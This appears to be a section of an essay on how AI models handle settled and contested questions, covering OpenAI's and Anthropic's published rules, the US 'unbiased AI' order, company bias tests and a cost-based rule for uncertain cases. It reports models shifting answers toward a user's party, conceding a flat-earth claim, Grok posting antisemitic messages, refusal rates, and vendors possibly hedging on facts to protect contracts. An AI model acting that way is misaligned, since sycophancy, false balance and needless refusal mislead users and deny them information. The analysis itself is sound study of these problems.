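For a question about brain death in Jewish law, a survey of ordinary Jews wouldn't be enough, since many don't know what the legal authorities have said. A developer would also need to consult rabbis from different movements and decide whose rulings count as part of the tradition.

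## Which form do developers and governments prescribe?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave, and the US government has set rules for the models it buys. All three want models to state settled facts plainly, and both companies want a range of views on contested questions. They differ on how much space each view should get and on how a model should respond when asked for its opinion. None tells models to reproduce a population's answers.

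### OpenAI's Model Spec

The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) advised the model not to try to change anyone's mind. In one example, a user claims that the Earth is flat. The model explains the scientific consensus, but when the user repeats the claim, it replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. A model trained on this example might give up a settled answer once a user objects twice.

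OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025 version) is firmer. The model should be objective by default, but the form of an objective answer depends on the question. Factual questions get a clear answer based on the evidence. Moral questions and matters of public debate usually get several perspectives, each in its strongest form. Moral questions on which one view overwhelmingly dominates are an exception, so the model shouldn't treat "Is slavery bad?" as a debate between equally valid views.

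The model should also say how much support each view has and give it attention in proportion. "Support" could mean evidence or popularity, an ambiguity shared by the 2024 definition of a reasonable answer. Neither is a good guide to how much space each view should get on a question of values such as assisted dying.

Users can ask for a single perspective instead. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists objectivity as a "user-level" rule, which users can override with an explicit request. Hints in the conversation can override only the weaker rules that OpenAI calls guidelines.

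OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. In August 2025 it compared the rules with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the Spec and that the company made changes where they didn't. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This affects loaded questions, such as "Why have scientists abandoned evolution?"

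The latest version, of 29 October 2026, drops most of the detailed advice on style but makes objectivity a firmer default. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a perspective, but that the model shouldn't infer one from what they seem to want to hear.

In one of the new examples, a user who once called herself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits deference to government agencies. The good answer gives the arguments of the decision's supporters and critics, while the bad one opens with a complaint about the court's conservative majority. OpenAI thus distinguishes a perspective the user chose from one the model guessed.

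In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi complains that many of this version's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The Democrat example is fairly easy. It would be harder if she had written "Give me the progressive angle on the news" in March and asked about the decision in June. She chose the perspective but may have forgotten, so the model could remind her by beginning with "From the progressive angle you asked for".

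OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment fell well short, since all six shifted their answers towards the user's party when she mentioned it.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 to replace a list of standalone principles. Anthropic uses it to explain its intentions and to produce training data. *Claude's Constitution* compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people with very different politics. Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues.

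This reticence mainly covers questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it. Anthropic also warns against false balance. These rules are close to the epistemic criterion, but they leave Claude to judge who counts as reasonable.

Claude can also argue for or explain a view without endorsing it. Anthropic doesn't consider it lying to write persuasively at a user's request or to explain what a religious teaching means to believers.

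Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how to balance political views. In its post on election safeguards, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour, whereas OpenAI's 2025 text calls for attention in proportion to support. The two approaches might produce similar answers on abortion, which divides Americans fairly evenly, but OpenAI's could give a small minority's view much less room if the model took "support" to mean popularity.

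Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained models on a statement that they don't generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. This can conflict with writing one-sided essays. A campaign could use the student's debate speech against assisted dying as an advertisement without changing it, so Claude has to decide from the context whether it is helping her practise or helping a campaign persuade voters.

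### What have Google, Meta and xAI published?

The other large developers have published less detailed rules on contested questions. Google says in its approach to the Gemini app that Gemini should respond with a range of views if a user asks for an opinion without sharing her own. Google is less clear about what Gemini should do if she has shared her opinion, which is when sycophancy is most likely.

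When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its goal was for them to explain both sides of a contentious issue without favouring either, but it did not set detailed rules. Meta reported that the models refused fewer than 2 per cent of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3.

Since May 2025, xAI has published the standing instructions for its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 they included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Requiring evidence was reasonable, but that requirement should apply to every claim. By singling out politically incorrect claims, xAI encouraged Grok to look for unpopular conclusions before examining the evidence.

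### The US rules on "unbiased AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets out two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy, and does not cover the ones companies sell to the public.

The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory (Federal Register, 2025). This amounts to a single answer with its uncertainty stated.

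The second is ideological neutrality, which requires models to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order therefore allows a chosen perspective, and a built-in slant if the developer discloses it. It doesn't require a range of views, so a model that refused every question about abortion could still count as neutral, even though it would be useless to a health official.

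*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of 11 December from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how agencies must apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report problems. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies can also ask about training and evaluations, and that they had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its staff to put both principles into all new solicitations and orders for language models.

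The memo mainly requires disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's summary, notes that the memo doesn't ban any particular model. An article in Lawfare objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get a "free pass". An agency could therefore meet the paperwork requirements without checking whether its model gives a clear answer about vaccines or a fair account of the abortion debate.

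### When a factual question becomes partisan

The two principles can conflict when a factual finding is associated with one party. Suppose a federal personnel officer asks whether American employers discriminate against Black applicants. For a study published in 2022, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. Under the truth-seeking principle, the model should report this result.

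But the study is called *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, and the order lists systemic racism among the concepts it associates with DEI. A vendor that feared losing a contract might train its model to say that people disagree about whether employers discriminate. That answer would be false balance, because the experiment measured a difference in how employers treated otherwise similar applications.

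A careful reading of the order avoids most of the conflict. The size of the gap is a finding, not an ideological judgement. Whether the agency should respond with a diversity programme depends partly on values, so the model can give a range of views on that. But an official may read the order less carefully, and it doesn't establish which principle comes first. If the agency ends the contract because the model broke the rules, the vendor must pay to remove the model. Vendors may therefore think it safer to hedge than to state an unwelcome fact.

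China goes further and prescribes political content directly. Its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of those it should. A refusal under these rules may show only that the government has closed a question, as the Soviet authorities closed the debate on genetics.

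### Five queries under three sets of rules

The table shows the form each text assigns to five queries. OpenAI's column follows the 2025 version of the Spec and the 2026 rule on explicit requests.

| Query | OpenAI | Anthropic | US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the Earth round?" | Single answer | Single answer | Single answer |
| "Was slavery wrong?" | Single answer | No specific rule, but a single answer fits the limits on reticence | Silent |
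| "Is abortion wrong?" | Range of views, with the support for each | Range of views, in neutral terms | No form required, but no undisclosed partisan judgement |
| "Write an essay against abortion." | Chosen perspective | Chosen perspective | Allowed, because the user asked for it |
| "What do you think about abortion?" | No personal opinion, but an offer to explain the arguments | Claude may decline while acknowledging that it has a view | Silent on whether a model may have a view |

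Agencies rarely need a model's moral judgement, which makes the US order's omission of slavery less important. The last row shows a more practical disagreement. A user may find Anthropic's approach more honest if the model does lean one way, as many models did when Triedman and Shmatikov forced them to choose. But reading "I have a view that I won't share" may also make her curious enough to keep asking, and she could then give the answer too much weight.

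### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias in late 2025. They wrote the prompts, chose the criteria and used language models as graders, so the results are self-reported. Anthropic had a particular reason to publish because, according to Fortune (2025), White House AI adviser David Sacks had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology.

OpenAI described its test in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025). It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader looked for five faults:

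- dismissing the user's view
- escalating her political language
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Because that estimate includes replies to requests for recipes and computer code, it doesn't measure how often replies to political questions, such as those about gun control, are biased.

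Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In each pair, one prompt asked for something from the left and the other for its counterpart from the right, such as two persuasive essays on health care. A grader then compared the quality of the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66.

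Anthropic also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing perspectives. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 28 per cent. A higher score isn't always better, since many prompts were requests to argue for one side.

The scores also depend on the grader and the choice of prompts. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a Claude grader marked pairs of replies as uneven if both were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive, while a GPT grader seemed to put less weight on such differences. Anthropic found that Llama 4 refused 9 per cent of requests, far more than Meta had reported, but both figures could be accurate for the sets of prompts each company used.

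A more basic problem is that tests of even-handedness don't measure accuracy. A model could get a perfect score on a pair of prompts by writing equally polished essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism. Developers therefore need to restrict these tests to contested questions or score accuracy separately.

An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 rules from published specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The rules cover much more than politics. The audit used the developers' own models as judges, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its own developer's judge.

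### Can a model be neutral at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can only approximate neutrality, because people disagree about what is neutral and bias can enter through the training data, the algorithm or the way users ask questions. That disagreement affects Anthropic's rule about neutral terms when the subject is abortion. "Fetus" is the medical word, but some opponents of abortion think it sounds dehumanizing, while supporters of abortion rights object that "unborn child" assumes the conclusion.

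They also argue that complete neutrality isn't always desirable. Still, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight techniques for getting closer to it. Some apply to a single reply. A model can refuse a political question, discuss the subject without taking a side, set out the reasonable views, or say openly that its answer is biased. Others apply to a whole system, such as applying the same rule to requests from every side.

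Refusing to answer anyone is even-handed, but it deprives users of information they may need before an election. Presenting a range of views is more useful, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Disclosure is easy, and the US order relies on it, but a user who is told that an answer leans left still doesn't know which arguments it left out.

The last technique depends on many models having different outlooks. That variety could prevent one company's bias from influencing a whole country, as competition between newspapers can. But a parent who wants advice on school uniforms will probably ask only one chatbot, and its answer may be just as one-sided no matter how many competitors it has.

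## How well can a model recognise the type of question, and what should it do when unsure?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules only work if the model can tell which type of question the user has asked. A model that tries to avoid false balance will still produce it if it mistakes a settled question for a contested one. Researchers have tested how well models sort prompts by the kind of answers each prompt allows, but distinguishing settled questions from contested ones is a different and probably harder task.

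### Eight kinds of task

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides prompts into eight categories according to how one good answer can differ from another. Models tend to repeat themselves, which is a problem when someone asks for a second joke but appropriate when someone repeats a factual question.

| Category | Example | How good answers can differ |
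|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" | Only in wording |
| Several correct answers | "Name one Spanish-speaking country." | Different correct answers |
| Random choice | "Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice." | Different random results |
| Problem with one solution | "How many divisors does 196 have?" | Different methods, same result |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
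| Encyclopedia question | "Why is Isaac Newton famous?" | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | "Tell me a riddle." | Different plots, tones, genres and so on |
| Advice or opinion | "What is a good Mother's day gift?" | Different views |

The method has two steps. The model first assigns the prompt to a category, then receives an instruction written for that category. For a maths problem, the model is told that there is one correct answer and that it should give several solutions using different strategies. For a request for advice, it is told to give responses that each express a different viewpoint. If a prompt fits none of the categories, the model can answer as it normally would.

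Jain and colleagues tried this on 344 prompts with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They collected five answers to each prompt, either all at once or one at a time. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini then also judged how many of the five were meaningfully different, and the researchers averaged their counts. The ideal count is one for a question with one correct answer and up to five for a request for advice.

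On questions with only one correct answer, general instructions to give different responses led GPT-4o to produce an average of 1.94 different answers when it wrote all five at once and 2.19 when it wrote them one at a time. Claude and Gemini averaged between 1.15 and 1.60. With the instructions for each category, all three commercial models stayed between 1.00 and 1.08. These instructions also increased variety where users might want it. When Claude answered requests for advice one answer at a time, the number of different views rose from 2.98 to 4.11.

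The commercial models chose the same category as the researchers for 82 to 86 per cent of prompts, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 46 per cent for Mistral. Even the higher figures may overstate how well the models would do on ordinary prompts. Of the 344 prompts, 150 came from three datasets that each contained a single kind of task (obscure facts, maths problems or household puzzles). A model that recognised only those would score 44 per cent. The two researchers who sorted most of the other prompts by hand disagreed about only 11 of them. All five models are old, so current ones may do better.

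The researchers also tested their definitions of a meaningful difference with 22 people, who compared 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers. Half of them used their own judgement of whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and the other half used the definition for that category. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions seem close to what people already think. The study left out the maths problems and participants didn't sort prompts, so it can't show whether people would agree with the categories themselves.

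### Why these categories aren't enough

The eight categories describe the task, not the state of the evidence. "Is abortion wrong?", "What is a good Mother's day gift?" and "Should I vaccinate my baby?" all ask for an opinion. For the vaccination question, the method would have the model write several responses with different viewpoints, which could create false balance even though the model had chosen the right category.

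Encyclopedia questions have a similar problem. One prompt in the study asked whether any major countries had brought back the death penalty after prohibiting it. One answer mentioned Pakistan and another American states. Jain and colleagues present these as different factual perspectives, but they are different facts, and a user would be better off with both in one reply. The instruction for this category requires credible references, which should exclude the worst claims but wouldn't exclude every claim that a few qualified people still defend against the evidence.

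The method also puts each viewpoint in a separate response, so a user who receives only one of the five gets a single answer, however varied the other four are.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler filter to build Infinity-Chat, a collection of real questions people had asked a chatbot. They used GPT-4o to classify 37,426 short English queries by, among other things, whether each allowed one valid response or several. This yielded 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones.

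Most of the open-ended queries don't involve disagreement. Creative content accounts for 58 per cent of them, including requests for product descriptions and mottos. Someone who wants a two-sentence advert for iPhone cases isn't asking for a range of views on them. The filter could still be a useful first step, because a query with only one valid response doesn't need a range. But a developer would then have to separate contested questions from requests for poems or gift ideas and from questions that leave out a detail.

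### Disagreement among people

*DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to label controversial questions on a large scale. Five people rated each of 29,201 Quora questions on how likely it was to provoke strong emotion in the general public, and how likely people were to hold diverse and opposing opinions on it. The researchers counted a question as controversial if its average rating was at least 4 on both measures, and 2,281 questions met this threshold.

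Rating questions separately for emotion and disagreement makes it easier to distinguish conflicts of values from differences in taste, which the philosophers' criteria for controversy failed to do. "Does God exist?" is high on both. "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" is high only on disagreement, so a model could answer it lightly. "Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason?" provokes emotion but little disagreement, and "Is the Earth flat?" provokes little of either.

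However, the ratings don't measure evidence. The question of whether vaccines cause autism might well score high on both ratings, because many people feel strongly about it and disagree. A dispute among physicists about dark matter would probably be rated much like the cheerful dogs example, since few people get upset about it.

The raters often disagreed too. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored about 0.35 for both ratings. All were native English speakers who had long lived in an English-speaking country in Western Europe. They had to estimate how the "Western world" would react, so the labels might not suit users in India or Nigeria.

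GPT-3.5 was a poor substitute for the human raters. The researchers had used it to choose likely candidates, and it gave 24,429 of the 29,201 questions a controversy score of 4 or 5 out of 5. At least nine in ten of those fell below the threshold for human ratings. Its scores and the human ratings weren't on the same scale, but a developer who relied on the model's scores would have treated far more questions as controversial than the raters did.

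Comparing survey answers from the public and relevant experts would be more informative than surveying either group alone. If a factual question divides the public but not experts who are free to disagree, it is probably settled, and the model should explain why so many people doubt the answer. If the experts are divided too, the question may be contested. The comparison is less useful for questions about values, because experts have no special authority on them. Nobody has surveyed either group on most questions users ask.

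### Disagreement among sources

A chatbot that searches the web can check whether the documents it finds agree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, break a reply into separate claims and have a model label each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. They then calculate the share of claims in conflict, and also how one-sided the disagreement is. For a claim with n₊ supporting and n₋ contradicting documents, this second measure is

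n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

averaged over all the claims in the reply. Nine supporting documents and one contradicting document give 0.1, while an equal split gives 0.5.

The detection step worked well on a benchmark of 2,293 claims, where Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90 per cent of the conflicts and correctly cleared 98 per cent of the other claims. When the researchers checked 50 of its errors, they traced 28 to incorrect or outdated labels in the benchmark.

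But finding a conflict doesn't tell the model what caused it. The benchmark includes these three questions:

| Question | Why the documents conflict | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique? | Designers disagree | Range of views |
| What is the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin? | The figures come from different times | Single answer with a date |
| What year was the University of Warsaw established? | Someone planted false dates | Single answer, 1816 |

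A model that took every conflict between documents as a sign of a contested question would give a range of views on the founding date of a university. This could happen often, since an earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues found contradictory documents for 25 per cent of general questions, even when the questions were unambiguous.

Sometimes a conflict means the answer is too sweeping. In September 2025 the search chatbot Perplexity answered "Should we all get vaccinated?" with a firm yes for everyone, although some of the pages it had found mentioned exceptions such as severe allergies. The user needed a single answer that mentioned who should check with a doctor first, rather than arguments for and against vaccination.

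The score's main weakness is that it counts every document equally, so a conspiracy website has the same weight as a medical journal. In one test, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. When the researchers told it that its documents conflicted and asked it to reconsider, it switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages claimed that chewing gum was illegal, even though pages that repeat the same mistake aren't independent sources.

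Such failures were rare on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite initially gave wrong answers to 50 questions where its documents conflicted. Given information about the conflicts, it corrected 37 of those answers and changed only five of its 171 correct answers to wrong ones. Because these questions had correct answers, the conflicts were a reason to look more closely rather than to present two sides.

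Models also tend to leave real conflicts out of their replies. Liu and colleagues gave three models contradictory documents on contentious subjects and asked for short reports. About half of the claims in the reports conflicted, and detailed instructions to hedge made little difference. The scoring may explain part of this, because it can count "A reports X" and "B reports Y" as two conflicting claims even when the whole paragraph is balanced.

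### Variation in the model's own answers

A simpler test is to ask the model the same question several times, taking steady answers as a sign that the question is settled and varied answers as a sign that it is contested. But Jain and colleagues found more variation on questions with one correct answer than on requests for advice or opinions. With ordinary sampling at a medium setting, GPT-4o averaged 2.11 different answers out of five on the first kind and 1.19 different views on the second. Gemini's averages were 2.55 and 1.40.

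The factual questions were obscure ones that large models often get wrong, so guessing caused much of the variation in answers. Asked which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award, GPT-4o answered Apache Hadoop in one response and Eclipse in another. The award went to Mach, an operating-system project. Nobody disputes this, so it would be absurd to present Hadoop and Eclipse as two views. Wu and Bodhwani warn more generally that a wide spread of answers may reflect real disagreement or just unsupported uncertainty.

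A narrow spread of responses is no more reliable. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 responses from each model to 100 open-ended queries. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same query was above 0.8, whereas unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Asking other models doesn't help much, because different models also gave similar responses. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. People know that other metaphors are possible, but if a model repeats one political opinion, they may think it is the only reasonable answer.

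Variation in a model's answers is therefore a better sign that the model doesn't know something than that people disagree. If its answers to a factual question keep changing, it should look the answer up or say that it isn't sure.

The epistemic criterion suggests a more direct test than any of these counts. The model could write the best case for each answer and then check its claims against reliable sources. If one side's case always depends on a false claim, the question is probably settled. If both cases pass this check but rest on different values, it is probably contested. The checking should be a separate step, since Adas and colleagues found that asking a model for one-sided reasons can change its answer. Developers would still need to test how often this procedure gives the right result.

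### Who chooses the form?

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that can produce all three pluralist forms. It adds six small models to a large one. The small models come from further training on left-wing, centrist or right-wing material, taken from either news or social media, and each writes a comment on the user's question. The large model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

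- For a range of views, it summarises all the comments in one reply.
- For a chosen perspective, it picks the comment that best reflects that perspective and bases its reply on it.
- For a population distribution, it works out the probability of each answer separately after reading each comment, then takes a weighted average.

The weights in the third case are the communities' shares of the population. Suppose one community makes up 60 per cent of a town and a second makes up the other 40 per cent. If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 after reading the first community's comment and 0.2 after reading the second's, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

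The system covered 68.5 per cent more of the relevant values on average when giving a range of views. A developer can also add a model for a community that the others represent badly, without retraining the large model. But the six original models all represent political communities, and they were less useful on health questions. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark for pluralism in health care, reports that prompting a model for diverse views covered the range better than the six-model system. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, running several models for each reply also adds complexity and delay.

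*Modular Pluralism* leaves the choice among the three forms to the "usage context", and in its tests the researchers chose the form for each dataset in advance. The system has no component for recognising that a question, such as one about antibiotics, needs none of the three.

One of those tests used moral scenarios with two possible actions. The model was supposed to choose one action every time in the clear cases and split its choices equally in the ambiguous ones. Tuned models were suitably certain in the clear cases but overconfident in the ambiguous ones, while untuned models had the opposite problem. Adding the comments moved both kinds of model towards the middle and gave the best overall result. That suggests tuned models became less confident in the clear cases as well as the ambiguous ones. To do well on both, a model would have to recognise which kind of case it was facing.

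A model can avoid much of the guesswork about question types if people choose some forms of answer themselves. A user who asks for a particular perspective has already chosen the form. A research team that wants simulated respondents can say so in the standing instructions, so the model never needs to guess that someone wants a population distribution. For most other questions on which people disagree, the model only has to choose between a single answer and a range of views, and it should make that choice separately for each part of a mixed prompt.

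### A rule for uncertain cases

Even a fairly accurate classifier can leave a lot of doubt about that choice. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 questions are contested, and that a classifier is right 85 per cent of the time on both contested and uncontested questions. The share of contested questions is in line with an early estimate by Sun and colleagues that over 90 per cent of the Quora questions weren't controversial. The 85 per cent is the commercial models' score on the eight categories, used here because the studies above don't measure accuracy on this distinction.

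The classifier would correctly flag 85 contested questions, but it would also flag 135 of the 900 settled ones. Only 39 per cent of the flagged questions (85 of 220) would therefore be contested. If the model answered every flagged question with a range of views, most of those answers would create false balance.

What it should do instead depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the question is contested, F the cost of false balance and O the cost of an overconfident verdict. If the right form costs nothing, then

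Expected cost of a range = (1 − p) × F

Expected cost of a single answer = p × O

The range is the better choice when (1 − p)F is less than pO, which is the same as

p > F / (F + O)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the model should give a range when p is above 0.5. If false balance is more harmful, the threshold is higher.

The next two examples use invented losses to show how the rule works. In both, p is 0.4, close to the figure for a flagged question.

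A man asks whether hibiscus tea can replace his blood-pressure tablets. If the question is settled and the model gives both sides, he may stop taking the tablets, so F is 8. If the question is contested and the model firmly tells him to keep taking the tablets, he loses little, so O is 2. The threshold is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, and the model should give a single answer.

A head teacher asks whether to ban phones at lunchtime. If the question is settled, a range of views mostly wastes her time, so the harm, F, is 1. If it is contested, a single answer may lead her to impose a rule before parents and pupils have had their say, so the harm, O, is 4. The probability that the question is contested is above the threshold of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the model should give a range, even though the question is more likely to be settled.

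The model can also give the range of views and say where the weight of evidence lies. For the man with high blood pressure, it could write that large trials support his tablets, that small trials suggest hibiscus tea can lower blood pressure, and that none of the small trials has shown that the tea prevents strokes. It could then advise him to keep taking the tablets unless his doctor changes the prescription. The table compares this option with the other two, again using invented penalties.

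| Question | Reply | Cost if settled | Cost if contested | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Range alone | 8 | 0 | 4.80 |
| Tea | Single answer | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Tea | Range with weight of evidence | 1 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| Phones | Range alone | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Phones | Single answer | 0 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Phones | Range with weight of evidence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

Telling the reader which view has better support reduces the harm from false balance. Including the other views reduces the harm from overconfidence, because the reader can still disagree. Some harm remains in both cases, since the model may misjudge the evidence or the reader may pay more attention to the arguments than to the model's statement about which is better supported.

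For the tea, the advantage over a single answer is small and depends on how well the statement works. If an answer with the statement did 2 units of harm on a settled question instead of 1, its expected harm would rise to 1.32 and the single answer would be better. Koehler's experiments suggest that one sentence wouldn't remove all the harm.

A model that doesn't know whether a question is settled can't honestly write that "experts agree". It can describe the evidence it has found, such as how large any trials were and what they measured.

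A clarifying question can reduce both costs further if the doubt comes from the user's wording. The head teacher may be asking whether bans improve exam results, a factual question that research might answer, or whether a ban would be fair to her pupils, which depends on values. If her reply removed the doubt completely, the only remaining cost would be her time answering. Asking would then be worthwhile if that cost was below 0.4, the expected cost of the best alternative in the table.

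The rule has limits that better numbers won't fix. It assumes that the model can give the right answer to a settled question, which GPT-4o couldn't do for the software award. It should also count only harm to users and anyone else their decisions affect. A company that fears being called biased has its own reason to set O high, and its model would then hedge on vaccines to protect the company.

A clarifying question doesn't help when the doubt is about the science. The man with high blood pressure can't tell the model whether the trials of hibiscus tea are good enough. The model could usefully ask which tablets he takes, but it should first tell him not to stop taking them.
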